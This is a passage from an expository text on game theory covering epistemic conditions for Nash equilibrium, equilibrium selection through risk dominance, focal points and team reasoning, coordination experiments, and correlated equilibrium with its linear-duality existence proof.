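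Now suppose the players have no common prior. Matt thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but that the coins will match with probability 3/4. West is then worth 2.25 to him, and he chooses it. Row and Column each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and both expect Matt to choose West. All of this is common knowledge. Everyone is rational, and any two players agree about the third, but their beliefs do not form an equilibrium because West is not a best response to two independent fair coins.

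A common prior would rule these beliefs out. Row thinks the coins match with probability 1/2, Matt thinks 3/4, and they both know it. Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't disagree about a probability when their opinions are common knowledge.

In another version of the example, the players have a common prior but only mutual knowledge of the conjectures. There are three possible cases, with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. Row and Column learn which case holds, and in every case their coins are independent and fair. Matt sees only a letter, which depends on the case and the coins:

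| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins match** | A | B | C |
| **Coins differ** | D | A | B |

If Matt sees A, either the coins match in case 1 or they differ in case 2. Case 1 is three times as likely, so he assigns probability 3/4 to the coins matching and chooses West. If he sees B, he assigns the same probability and makes the same choice. He chooses East only if he sees D, because he then knows that the coins differ.

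Suppose case 2 holds and the coins match, so Matt sees B. Row and Column know that he saw A or B, and therefore know his conjecture. Matt knows that the case is 2 or 3, and in both, Row and Column consider each other's coins fair and expect West. So each player knows the others' conjectures, and the conjectures about each player agree, but they are not an equilibrium. The conjectures aren't common knowledge, because Matt thinks case 3 is possible, and in case 3 Row would think that Matt might have seen C and be certain that the coins match. Adding more cases gives as many levels of mutual knowledge as one likes without restoring equilibrium.

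### Later amendments

Aumann and Brandenburger's assumptions can imply common knowledge of rationality, although they don't include it. Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, showed that they do imply it if the payoffs are common knowledge, as many applications assume. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Polak, 1999) is a published note on the point.

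The appendix by Aumann and Brandenburger, which credits Polak, proves that the assumptions of their theorems imply common knowledge of rationality if the payoffs and the conjectures are both common knowledge. Under those assumptions, every strategy that anyone expects from a player is a best response to that player's conjecture. Everyone knows that the player will choose one of these strategies, and hence that the player will act rationally. This inference uses only the payoffs and the conjectures, which are common knowledge, so everyone also knows that everyone else can make it, and so on at every level. The theorem for three or more players therefore avoids assuming common knowledge of rationality only if the payoffs are not common knowledge.

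*Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria* (Barelli, 2009) weakens the assumptions. A common prior excludes every bet that the players would all accept, including bets about each other's private beliefs, which nobody could settle. Barelli replaces it with a condition that excludes only bets on events the players can verify, and he also needs less common knowledge. This condition would still exclude the first version of Matt's beliefs, because Matt would agree to receive 3 from Row if the coins match and pay 5 if they differ, and both of them would expect to gain 1.

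Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, impose conditions only on some pairs of players. The working paper *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium* describes the conditions as common knowledge of conjectures and mutual knowledge of rationality within each pair. The pairs must connect all the players, and the remaining players must stay connected if any one player is removed. Four players in a ring meet this requirement if each is paired with both neighbours. Players who aren't paired may doubt each other's rationality, so these conditions don't imply even mutual knowledge of rationality.

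All the standard models also assume that players know exactly what probabilities they themselves assign. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* argues against this assumption that most people couldn't say at what odds they would bet on an election result. It shows that results based on a common prior can fail when players are unsure of their own beliefs, and gives weaker conditions under which conjectures still form an equilibrium.

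### Where would the knowledge come from?

These amendments reduce how much the players must know, but the original theorems and the weaker versions still assume that players know at least some of each other's conjectures. Dekel and Gul point out in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that this assumption is stronger than it looks. Two people can both be certain that it will rain and be wrong, but if both players are certain that Row holds a particular conjecture, they must be right, because Row knows Row's own conjecture. Mutual certainty of conjectures therefore guarantees that each player is right about the other's conjecture.

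For this reason, Dekel and Gul have doubts about Nash equilibrium even in two-player games. They have "serious doubts" about it in games with more players, where the theorem also needs the common prior.

Aumann and Brandenburger give one example of how such knowledge could arise. A car buyer knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics are, so she knows his conjecture about her. Aumann and Brandenburger rightly add that they don't want to make too much of the example. The salesman also has to know what the buyer expects of him. The statistics come from earlier sales, so the players' knowledge comes from experience rather than reasoning, and that experience helps only if this buyer behaves like the earlier ones.

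The theorems also don't determine which equilibrium players should expect. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that for any equilibrium of any game, there are beliefs that satisfy their conditions and lead to it. In the coordination game, players could know each other's conjectures at any of the three equilibria. Aumann and Brandenburger describe their approach as asking what players do and believe, not why. Their theorems apply to players whose conjectures already fit the same equilibrium, perhaps through a convention or because one outcome stands out, and don't explain how the conjectures came to do so.

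### Equilibrium without knowledge of rationality

In July 2026, Brandl and Brandt published a justification of equilibrium that starts from the payoffs instead of the players' conjectures. It works best in two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a minimum payoff, but that doesn't explain why a player should keep to it against an opponent who may be naive.

Consider a game together with all the smaller games that result from removing some of either player's pure strategies. In each of these games, label some of each player's strategies as plausible. Brandl and Brandt require the labels to meet two conditions:

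- **Rationality:** all of a player's plausible strategies are best responses to a single conjecture about the opponent.
- **Inheritance:** if we remove implausible strategies from a game, the plausible ones remain plausible in the smaller game.

In matching pennies, suppose that only heads is plausible for Row and only tails for Column. If we remove Column's heads, inheritance requires Row's heads to remain plausible. But Column can then show only tails, so Row's only best response is tails. Any other labelling that leaves out one of the four strategies fails similarly, so heads and tails must both be plausible for both players.

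In general, let $S$ be Row's plausible strategies and $T$ be Column's. If we remove Column's implausible strategies but keep all of Row's, everything in $S$ is still plausible by inheritance. By rationality, some conjecture $q$ about Column, confined to $T$, then makes every strategy in $S$ a best response. Removing Row's implausible strategies instead gives a conjecture $p$ about Row, confined to $S$, that makes every strategy in $T$ a best response. Then $(p, q)$ is an equilibrium. If the game and all its smaller games are non-degenerate, the only best responses to $q$ are the strategies that $p$ uses, and vice versa. The plausible strategies are therefore exactly those with positive probability in the equilibrium.

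This result differs from rationalizability because it requires a single conjecture, whereas rationalizability allows each strategy its own justification. Relaxing Brandl and Brandt's rationality condition in that way, while keeping inheritance, makes the set of rationalizable strategies the largest labelling that qualifies. The following zero-sum game, with Row's payoffs shown, illustrates the difference.

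| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| **Row: 2** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Row: 3** | 3 | −2 | −3 |

Both players choose 2 in the only equilibrium, but every strategy is rationalizable. Row's 1 is a best response to Column's 3, and Row's 3 is a best response to Column's 1. However, 1 and 3 cannot be the plausible strategies for both players, because Row would need a single conjecture, confined to Column's 1 and 3, that makes both of Row's strategies best responses. Row's 1 and 3 earn the same only if Column is equally likely to choose 1 or 3, and in that case each earns 0 while Row's 2 earns 1.5.

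A generic zero-sum game, meaning one without coincidences among the payoffs, has a single equilibrium, and so does every smaller game within it. Only one labelling then meets both conditions, so players who accept the conditions can work it out from the payoffs without knowing anything about each other's conjectures. This goes further than Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems towards explaining how players could reach equilibrium on their own.

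The result still requires both players to accept inheritance, which concerns smaller games that they aren't playing and which Brandl and Brandt describe as a mutual understanding. It identifies which strategies the players might use but not the probabilities, so Holmes would learn only that both stations are plausible. The argument fails with three or more players because, as Aumann and Brandenburger had found, players may disagree in their conjectures or treat the others' choices as correlated.

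Outside zero-sum games, there may be no suitable labelling at all, even if the game has only one equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt give this example:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row: 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: 3** | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: 4** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

Without Row's strategy 4, repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves each player only strategy 1, and without Row's 3 it leaves each only 2. If both 3 and 4 are removed, Column's 1 is plausible by inheritance from the first game and Column's 2 by inheritance from the second. A single conjecture must justify both. Column's 1 and 2 earn the same only if Row chooses 1 with probability 2/5, but then each earns 1.2 while Column's 3 earns 1.4. So no labelling meets both conditions, although the full game has a unique equilibrium, in which Row mixes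 3 and 4 and Column mixes 1 and 2.

The coordination game has the opposite problem, because three labellings meet the conditions. In each, the same strategies are plausible for both players: only 1, only 2, or both. Each labelling corresponds to one of the three equilibria, and Brandl and Brandt leave the choice among them to convention.

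## Choosing among several equilibria without communicating

The coordination game still has three equilibria after small changes to its payoffs, so the problem of choosing among them does not depend on the exact payoffs. Brandl and Brandt note that whole ranges of payoffs produce more than one equilibrium.

### When the choice does no harm

Players can safely take their parts from different equilibria if the equilibria are interchangeable, as they always are in two-person zero-sum games. To see why, let $(s_1, s_2)$ and $(t_1, t_2)$ be two equilibria of such a game, and let $p$ be Row's payoff, which Column wants to keep low. Then

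$$p(s_1,s_2) \ge p(t_1,s_2) \ge p(t_1,t_2) \ge p(s_1,t_2) \ge p(s_1,s_2).$$

The first and third inequalities hold because $s_1$ and $t_1$ are Row's best responses, and the other two hold because $t_2$ and $s_2$ are Column's. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs in it are equal. Row therefore does as well against $s_2$ with $t_1$ as with the best response $s_1$, and Column does as well against $t_1$ with $s_2$ as with the best response $t_2$. So $(t_1, s_2)$ is an equilibrium too, and the same argument shows that $(s_1, t_2)$ is one.

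Interchangeability ensures that the players reach an equilibrium, but not that the equilibrium is a good one. In the game where each player's payoff depends only on the other's choice, every profile is an equilibrium. Yet Nash gives the game an upper value of 1 and a lower value of 0 for each player, because a player's payoff depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

For other games, Nash defined sub-solutions, the largest sets of interchangeable equilibria. Players who have the same sub-solution in mind can each choose a strategy from it independently. The coordination game has three sub-solutions, each containing a single equilibrium, so its players still have to settle on one of the three.

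### An example where the players disagree

Nash's 1951 paper includes a game in which the players rank the equilibria differently:

| | Column: α | Column: β |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **Row: b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Column prefers the equilibrium (a, α) and Row prefers (b, β). If both hold out for their favourite, Row gets −4 and Column gets −1, and these payoffs are swapped if both give way. In a third, mixed equilibrium, Row chooses a with probability 1/4 and Column chooses α with probability 3/8. Each then expects −1/4, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium.

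Nash wrote beside this example that "empirical tests show a tendency toward (a, α)", but he gave no details of the tests. At a seminar that Kuhn and colleagues held in 1994, van Damme suggested that this happens because (a, α) is the less risky of the two. Row does best to choose a if the probability of α is above 3/8, and Column does best to choose α if the probability of a is above 1/4. Players who have no idea what to expect, and so give the other's two strategies equal probability, will therefore choose a and α.

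Harsanyi and Selten made this idea precise with risk dominance. When two players have two strategies each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of losses, where each player's loss is what they would lose if they alone switched strategies. At (a, α), Row would lose 5 and Column 6, so the product is 30. At (b, β), Row would lose 3 and Column 2, so the product is 6, and (a, α) is therefore risk-dominant. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten, so the scale of either player's payoffs doesn't affect the comparison. An equivalent test adds two probabilities: the 3/8 chance of α that Row needs before choosing a, and the 1/4 chance of a that Column needs before choosing α. Their sum is 5/8, and a sum below 1 also means that (a, α) is risk-dominant.

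The product comes from Nash's work on bargaining. Suppose two players each demand a share of some money, and get what they demand if the demands are compatible. Every exact division of the money is then an equilibrium. Nash assumed that the players were slightly unsure which demands were compatible. As he reduced this uncertainty towards zero, the equilibria approached the division that gives the largest product of the players' payoffs. Van Damme says that Harsanyi and Selten designed risk dominance to reproduce this result.

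A simpler criterion is payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. This criterion does not select an equilibrium in Nash's example, because each player prefers a different one. In the coordination game, the equilibrium where both players choose 1 is payoff-dominant. It is also risk-dominant, since the products of the losses are 4 and 1.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance can conflict. Suppose two players each choose an effort of 1 or 2, and each player's payoff is twice the lower of the two efforts minus 1.2 times their own effort. If both choose 2, they get 1.6 each. If both choose 1, they get 0.8 each. A player who chooses 2 while the other chooses 1 loses 0.4. Both choosing 2 is payoff-dominant, but a player does better by choosing 2 only if the other player will choose 2 with a probability above 0.6, so both choosing 1 is risk-dominant.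 Harsanyi and Selten's general theory of 1988 gives priority to payoff dominance in such cases.

### Focal points and conventions

Neither criterion helps when the equilibria have identical payoffs, yet people often coordinate anyway. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place. Most named the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all said they would go at noon. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that people expect one another to pick. He thought focal points would work even if the players' interests partly differed, because someone who would rather meet elsewhere still prefers the focal place to not meeting at all.

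*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of how language models play coordination games, distinguishes several ways an option can stand out. With primary salience, a player gives the first answer that comes to mind. With secondary salience, a player gives the answer most likely to come to the other player's mind. With Schelling salience, a player looks for something that would be obvious to anyone trying to solve a coordination problem, such as the Eiffel Tower for a meeting in Paris.

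Lewis used focal points to explain conventions. In his account, a convention is a regular way of behaving in a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if they do. Another regularity would also have worked, as driving on the left would in a country that drives on the right. All of this is common knowledge. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces many of the key ideas to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

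In one of Lewis's examples, a telephone call is cut off. If both people ring back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, the call does not resume. A town in which the original caller always rings back has solved the problem. Precedent makes this solution stand out, because people expect what worked before to happen again. Lewis's account explains well why an established convention lasts, but it needs some earlier success to serve as the precedent.

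### How well labels coordinate people

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people trying to coordinate do more than say what comes to mind. One group responded to prompts such as "name a flower" or "write down a number" however they liked. Another group earned money for matching an unknown partner's answer. About a third of the first group named the rose, compared with two thirds of the second. The most common number was 7 in the first group and 1 in the second. This difference suggests that people trying to coordinate looked for a number that was special in some way, rather than just one that they or their partner would think of first.

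In those games, all successful matches paid the same. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, studied what happens when some matches pay a player more than others. In their simplest game, two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing unless they matched. X stands out a little, perhaps because it comes first. In one version, both players got $5 for matching on either letter. In the others, Player 1 got more from matching on Y, and Player 2 got more from matching on X.

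van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated these games with 142 students in Germany, with payoffs in an experimental currency. The table shows how often randomly drawn pairs would have matched.

| Payoffs for matching on X | Payoffs for matching on Y | Crawford and colleagues | van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 64% | 93% |
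| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 47% | 50% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to destroy the advantage of the label. If a share $x$ of the people in Player 1's position choose X, and a share $y$ of those in Player 2's position do so, the probability of a match is

$$xy + (1-x)(1-y) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(x-\tfrac12\right)\left(y-\tfrac12\right).$$

The rate can therefore fall below one half only if most players on one side choose X and most on the other choose Y. In the version with payoffs of $5 and $6, 33 percent of players in the Player 1 position and 61 percent in the Player 2 position chose X, so most players on each side chose the letter that paid them more.

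Higher stakes seem to make people rely more on labels to coordinate, but only when both players are paid the same. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, had 288 students make a single choice between A and B. When both letters paid the same, the matching rate was 75 percent for a prize of 50 pence, 72 percent for £5 and 96 percent for £15. When the letters paid the players unequal amounts, the rate stayed at about 50 percent, even when the payoffs were £15 and £18.

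Level-k reasoning, in which players reason one or more steps from a guess about the other player, can explain these failures. Suppose each player starts by guessing that the other will choose the letter with the higher payoff for themselves. A level-1 player matches that guess by choosing the other's preferred letter. A level-2 player expects the other to do this and so chooses their own preferred letter, while a level-3 player goes back to choosing the other's. Two players at the same level therefore always choose different letters. When the payoffs are equal, players start from the label instead, guessing that the other will choose X, and every further step also leads to X.

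Van Elten and Penczynski found direct evidence for this explanation. Their participants decided in teams of two, and each sent their partner a message proposing a choice. The computer then carried out one partner's decision at random, which gave both a reason to explain their thinking. In the unequal X–Y games, about three quarters or more of the messages that showed some strategic reasoning started from the other team's wish for its higher payoff, and at most a tenth started from the letters X and Y. One participant expected the other team to take its best answer, so proposed giving way and hoped that the others were not reasoning in the same roundabout way. Another wrote "It depends on how far we think" and had little hope of working out the answer.

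Crawford and colleagues also used a circle with three slices, in which the bottom slice differed from the upper two in colour and position. When a match on any slice paid both players $5, the matching rate was 89 percent. When they raised the pay for the upper slices to $6, the rate fell to 35 percent, although every match still paid at least $5 each. Players chose the better-paid slices but could not easily tell which one their partner would choose. Two players who each pick an upper slice at random match half the time and expect $3 each, but they could both have had $5 by choosing the bottom slice. When van Elten and Penczynski repeated the games with an extra symbol on each slice, only 44 percent matched even with equal pay, perhaps because players had more than one feature to go by.

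### The weakest member of the group

In the X–Y games, the players at least had a reason to disagree. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used a game in which everyone ranks the equilibria in the same order. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times \text{lowest effort in the group} - 0.10 \times \text{own effort}.$$

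Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose an effort of 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when another chose 1 got $0.10. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, whatever its level, because a player who alone raises their effort pays more without raising the group's lowest effort, and a player who lowers it loses more money than they save. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traces the game back to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them do their part, though each could chase rabbits alone.

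Groups of 14 to 16 students played the game for ten rounds and learned the lowest effort after each one. Their first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72 percent were choosing an effort of 1, the worst of the seven equilibria. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 was never worse than any other choice, and within five rounds 96 percent of the players chose it. When the cost returned, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds, even though the players had understood the game well enough to choose 7 when it carried no risk and had just seen one another do so.

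If either all the others will choose 7 or at least one will choose 1, a player should try for the top equilibrium by choosing 7 only if the probability that all the others do so is above one half. With a single partner, that partner need only be more likely than not to choose 7, but in a group of 16 whose members decide independently, each of the other 15 would have to choose 7 with a probability of more than 95 percent.

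The results with pairs partly fit this calculation. Some of the same students later played in pairs, and when they kept the same partner, 90 percent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend. A smaller group therefore makes coordination easier, but players also seem to need the chance to show a particular partner what they will do.

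In a related experiment, payoffs depended on the median effort in a group of nine, so one cautious person could no longer hold everybody back. With few exceptions, each group settled on its own first-round median. Crawford concludes that payoff dominance and the usual refinements of equilibrium leave out the players' uncertainty about one another, which was what mattered in these experiments.

### Starting from a shared belief

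Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that would select a single equilibrium in any game. Their method, the tracing procedure, starts from a belief about how each player will act, which everyone shares, and gradually replaces it with what the players would actually do. Let $b$ be the profile of starting beliefs. For each $t$ between 0 and 1, consider a game in which player $i$ tries to maximise

$$(1-t)\,p_i(b; s_i) + t\,p_i(s).$$

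At $t = 0$ the players respond only to the starting beliefs, and at $t = 1$ they play the original game. The procedure follows a continuous path of equilibria from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ and selects the equilibrium at the end.

Suppose that matching on X gives Row 5 and Column 6, matching on Y gives Row 8 and Column 5, and each player is initially believed to be equally likely to choose X or Y. Against this belief, Row begins with Y, which is worth 4 compared with 2.5 for X, and Column begins with X, which is worth 3 compared with 2.5 for Y. As $t$ increases, the mismatch lowers both players' expected payoffs. Column becomes willing to switch at $t = 1/11$, before Row would at $t = 3/13$, so the procedure selects Y for both. Risk dominance also selects Y, because the products are 40 for Y and 30 for X.

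Harsanyi and Selten derive the players' shared starting belief from the payoffs by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the game can calculate it. This answers the possible objection that players in a coordination problem lack such a belief, but only if all the players have adopted the same rule. For games with two players and two strategies each, there is a good case for their rule, since risk dominance follows from axioms much like those behind Nash's bargaining solution. For larger games, van Damme said it was not clear that their definition was the most appropriate. He and Hans Carlsson had compared several concepts that agree on the small games but disagree on others, so two players who each followed a sensible theory could still fail to coordinate.

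A method that relies only on payoffs also ignores labels. If X and Y have the same payoffs, the tracing procedure does not select either, so the players randomise and match half the time. Most people in the experiments did better by choosing the letter that stood out.

### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden instead considered players who use team reasoning. Such a player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?", then looks for the rule that would work best if everybody followed it, and follows it. In the coordination game, both choosing 1 is clearly best for the pair, so each chooses 1. By the same reasoning, players choose the bottom slice when the upper slices pay slightly more but look alike.

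The usual objection is that team reasoning abandons best responses without giving individuals a reason to do so. If Row is unsure whether Column reasons this way, doing Row's part of the best plan may be a mistake. Bacharach replied that a team reasoner can take into account the chance that others are not reasoning as a team, and Sugden made the commitment depend on some assurance that they are. This makes the theory more reasonable, but players must again judge what to expect from each other. In the coordination game, the assurance can be weak, because choosing 1 is better whenever the other player does so with a probability above 1/3. In a minimum-effort game with 16 players, it would have to be close to certainty.

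It is also hard to tell from people's choices whether they use team reasoning. Someone who guesses that the other player is equally likely to choose 1 or 2 will also choose 1, for individual reasons. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tested the two explanations with games in which they predict different choices. Best responses to a random opponent did not fit the results, while team reasoning fit as the most common behaviour but did not explain all of it. Of the two experiments in *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), one strongly supported team reasoning, but the other supported the theory that players respond to beliefs about what others are naturally drawn to.

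People may switch between these ways of thinking. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found that players were more likely to look for what was best for both if it also gave them more equal payoffs than the alternatives. They were less likely to do so if other equilibria paid both players more, as in the game with two identical-looking, better-paid slices. In van Elten and Penczynski's messages, people often proposed using a label to coordinate, mainly in the games with equal payoffs. But only two messages possibly showed the change from "they" to "we" that Bacharach described, so many people may look for a rule that suits both sides without thinking of themselves as a team.

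### Using what has already happened

Labels help only if they lead the players to compatible actions. Crawford illustrates this with two traffic games. Drivers who meet head-on do well if both keep left or both keep right, while drivers who meet at a crossing do well if one goes and the other stops. The payoffs have the same structure, but at the crossing any rule that mentions only "go" and "stop" gives both drivers the same instruction. In the symmetric equilibrium that Nash's theorem guarantees, the drivers randomise and succeed only half the time.

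In 1990, Crawford and Hans Haller showed how players can escape this position if they meet repeatedly. Suppose that two people want to choose the same option, have no shared names for the options, and see after each round what both of them chose. With two options, they can only randomise at first. They match with probability 1/2 in each round, and once they have matched, they can both repeat their choices. The chance that they have not matched after five rounds is 1/32.

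Adding a third option lowers the players' probability of matching in the first round to 1/3. But if they miss, one option remains that neither has chosen. Both can identify it without a name because their first choices distinguish it from the other two, so they can be sure of matching in the second round by choosing it.

This solution doesn't help people who meet only once. It also assumes that the players draw the same lesson from the past. As Crawford wrote a year later, a repeated game "normally inherits the multiple-equilibrium problems" of the games that make it up. For example, after matching on one of two equally good options, the players could match forever if both stayed there or if both alternated between the two. The best defence of Crawford and Haller's approach is that players who want to match soon can rule out many ways of using the past, and that staying with what worked is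 the simplest of those that remain. But simplicity is another kind of salience, so this defence relies on the players finding the same rule obvious.

Players may fail to settle on the same equilibrium when their interests differ. In the messages van Elten and Penczynski studied, one proposal was that the two sides take turns getting the higher payoff. If one player alternated in this way while the other kept to the choice that had last worked, they would fail to coordinate in every second round.

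## Announcements, messages and mediators

Players who can't otherwise settle on the same equilibrium might follow an announcement from someone outside the game, or talk to each other before they choose. These statements aren't binding, so they matter only if players have reason to act on them.

### Public announcements

If someone announces an equilibrium to all the players but cannot enforce it, a player who expects the others to follow it still cannot gain by deviating alone, as with the book that advises every player. In the coordination game, meeting at 1 gives each player a payoff of 2 and meeting at 2 gives each a payoff of 1, so announcing either number can lead the players to meet there.

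A public announcement can make its content common knowledge, as the cook's did, but it can't make it common knowledge that the players will obey. How much they need to trust each other to do so depends on which equilibrium is announced. Row should follow an announcement of 1 if the probability that Column will follow it is above 1/3, but should follow an announcement of 2 only if that probability is above 2/3.

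In *Credible assignments in coordination games*, van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) ran experiments in which an outside party assigned players to an equilibrium. Players tended to comply when the equilibria were otherwise equally attractive. They complied less reliably when the assignment gave everyone less than another equilibrium did, or gave them unequal payoffs when equal ones were available. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* describes a related experiment in which the payoff-dominant equilibrium was the riskier one. Most players failed to reach it without an assignment, but most reached it every time with one.

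In *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005) define a credible assignment as one that participants follow, so nobody can tell from the payoffs alone whether an assignment is credible. They found credibility hard to achieve in a repeated public goods game.

### Private recommendations

A coordinator can sometimes do better by telling each player only that player's own part. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates this with a version of chicken, the game of two drivers heading for each other:

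| | Column: Swerve | Column: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row: Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver swerves with probability $y$, swerving earns $6y + 2(1-y)$ and going straight earns $7y$. These are equal when $y = 2/3$, and each driver then expects $14/3$, or about 4.67. A coordinator could toss a coin in public to decide who goes straight, which would give each driver 4.5 on average. Both swerving would give them 6 each, but publicly announcing that outcome would fail, because a driver who expected the other to swerve would go straight and earn 7.

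Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. The drivers know how the mediator picks. If the mediator tells Row to go straight, Row can infer that the mediator told Column to swerve. Going straight then earns Row 7, and swerving earns 6. If the mediator tells Row to swerve, Column is equally likely to have either instruction. Swerving then earns Row $(6+2)/2 = 4$ on average, and going straight earns $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$. Row should therefore obey either instruction if Column obeys, and the same holds for Column.

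Each driver expects $(6+2+7)/3 = 5$ under the mediator's plan. No public lottery over the equilibria could give both drivers that much, because their payoffs add up to only 9 in the pure equilibria and $28/3$ in the mixed one, compared with 10 under the plan. The gain comes from the outcome in which both swerve, and it depends on keeping each driver's instruction secret from the other. If the drivers learned that both had been told to swerve, each would want to go straight.

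Aumann had introduced this idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the mediator picks the profile $a$ of pure strategies. Write $a_i$ for player $i$'s part and $a_{-i}$ for the others' parts. The distribution $q$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every two strategies $c$ and $d$ of that player,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} q(c, a_{-i})\,\bigl[p_i(c, a_{-i}) - p_i(d, a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0.$$

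In words, a player who is told to play $c$ can't gain on average by playing $d$ instead, as long as the others follow their recommendations. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so one player's recommendation gives no information about the others'.

Correlation can't make every attractive outcome stable. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. If a coin toss decided which player defected, each would get 3 on average, more than from mutual cooperation. But the player chosen to cooperate would defect anyway, since defecting always gives a higher payoff.

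A correlated equilibrium can also be worse for the players than any Nash equilibrium that treats them alike. In chicken, the best symmetric correlated equilibrium has the mediator tell both drivers to swerve with probability 1/2, and recommend each outcome in which only one swerves with probability 1/4. Each driver expects a payoff of 5.25, and a driver told to swerve is indifferent between obeying and going straight. In the worst symmetric one, the mediator sends both drivers straight with probability 1/5 and recommends each outcome in which only one swerves with probability 2/5. Each driver expects 3.6, yet neither can gain by disobeying alone.

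Adding a mediator doesn't remove the original game's equilibria either. If Column ignores the recommendations and plays a strategy from a Nash equilibrium, Row loses nothing by ignoring them too and playing the matching strategy.

### Existence without a fixed-point theorem

Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, because it has a Nash equilibrium. In 1989, Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* gave a more elementary proof based on linear duality. MIT's 2024 lecture notes, *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, present this proof as a way to avoid relying on the much harder notion of Nash equilibrium.

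The proof uses an imaginary zero-sum game between a mediator and a critic. The mediator names a strategy profile. The critic names a player $i$ and a replacement, such as "play $d$ when the recommendation is $c$". If the profile gives player $i$ the strategy $c$, the critic pays the mediator what that player would lose by switching to $d$, or receives what the player would gain. Otherwise nobody pays. A mixed strategy that guarantees the mediator an expected payoff of at least zero is a correlated equilibrium, since no player can expect to gain from a replacement.

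By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the mediator has such a strategy if, for each mixed strategy of the critic, some reply gives the mediator at least zero. Let $y_i(c,d)$ be the probability that the critic names player $i$ and the replacement of $c$ by $d$. The mediator can reply by drawing each player's strategy independently from probabilities $x_i$ that satisfy, for every $c$,

$$x_i(c)\sum_d y_i(c,d) = \sum_d x_i(d)\,y_i(d,c).$$

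The left side is the probability that the replacements move away from $c$, and the right side is the probability that they move to $c$. A standard result about linear equations guarantees that such an $x_i$ always exists. For example, suppose the critic proposes to change Row's action from swerving to going straight with probability 0.3, and from going straight to swerving with probability 0.1. The mediator then has Row swerve with probability 1/4 and go straight with probability 3/4, so each change has probability 0.075.

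The replacements therefore leave the overall probabilities of each player's strategies unchanged. The other players choose independently, so on average nobody gains or loses, and the mediator receives exactly zero. By the minimax theorem, the mediator then has a single strategy that guarantees at least zero against every critic. The minimax theorem can be proved using only linear inequalities, so the argument doesn't need Brouwer's theorem. Hart and Schmeidler extended the result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

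### Private information in place of a mediator

Aumann's 1987 paper uses correlated equilibrium to describe rational players who have no mediator. He thought many people might find the usual argument for Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to choose, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He proved that if players have a common prior and are rational in every possible state of the world, the probabilities of their choices form a correlated equilibrium.

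To prove this, suppose that a player would choose $c$ after receiving any of several pieces of information. Given each of these, $c$ does at least as well as $d$. Averaging over them shows that $c$ does at least as well as $d$ given only that the player chose $c$. This is the inequality in the definition, with the player's private information in place of the mediator's recommendation.

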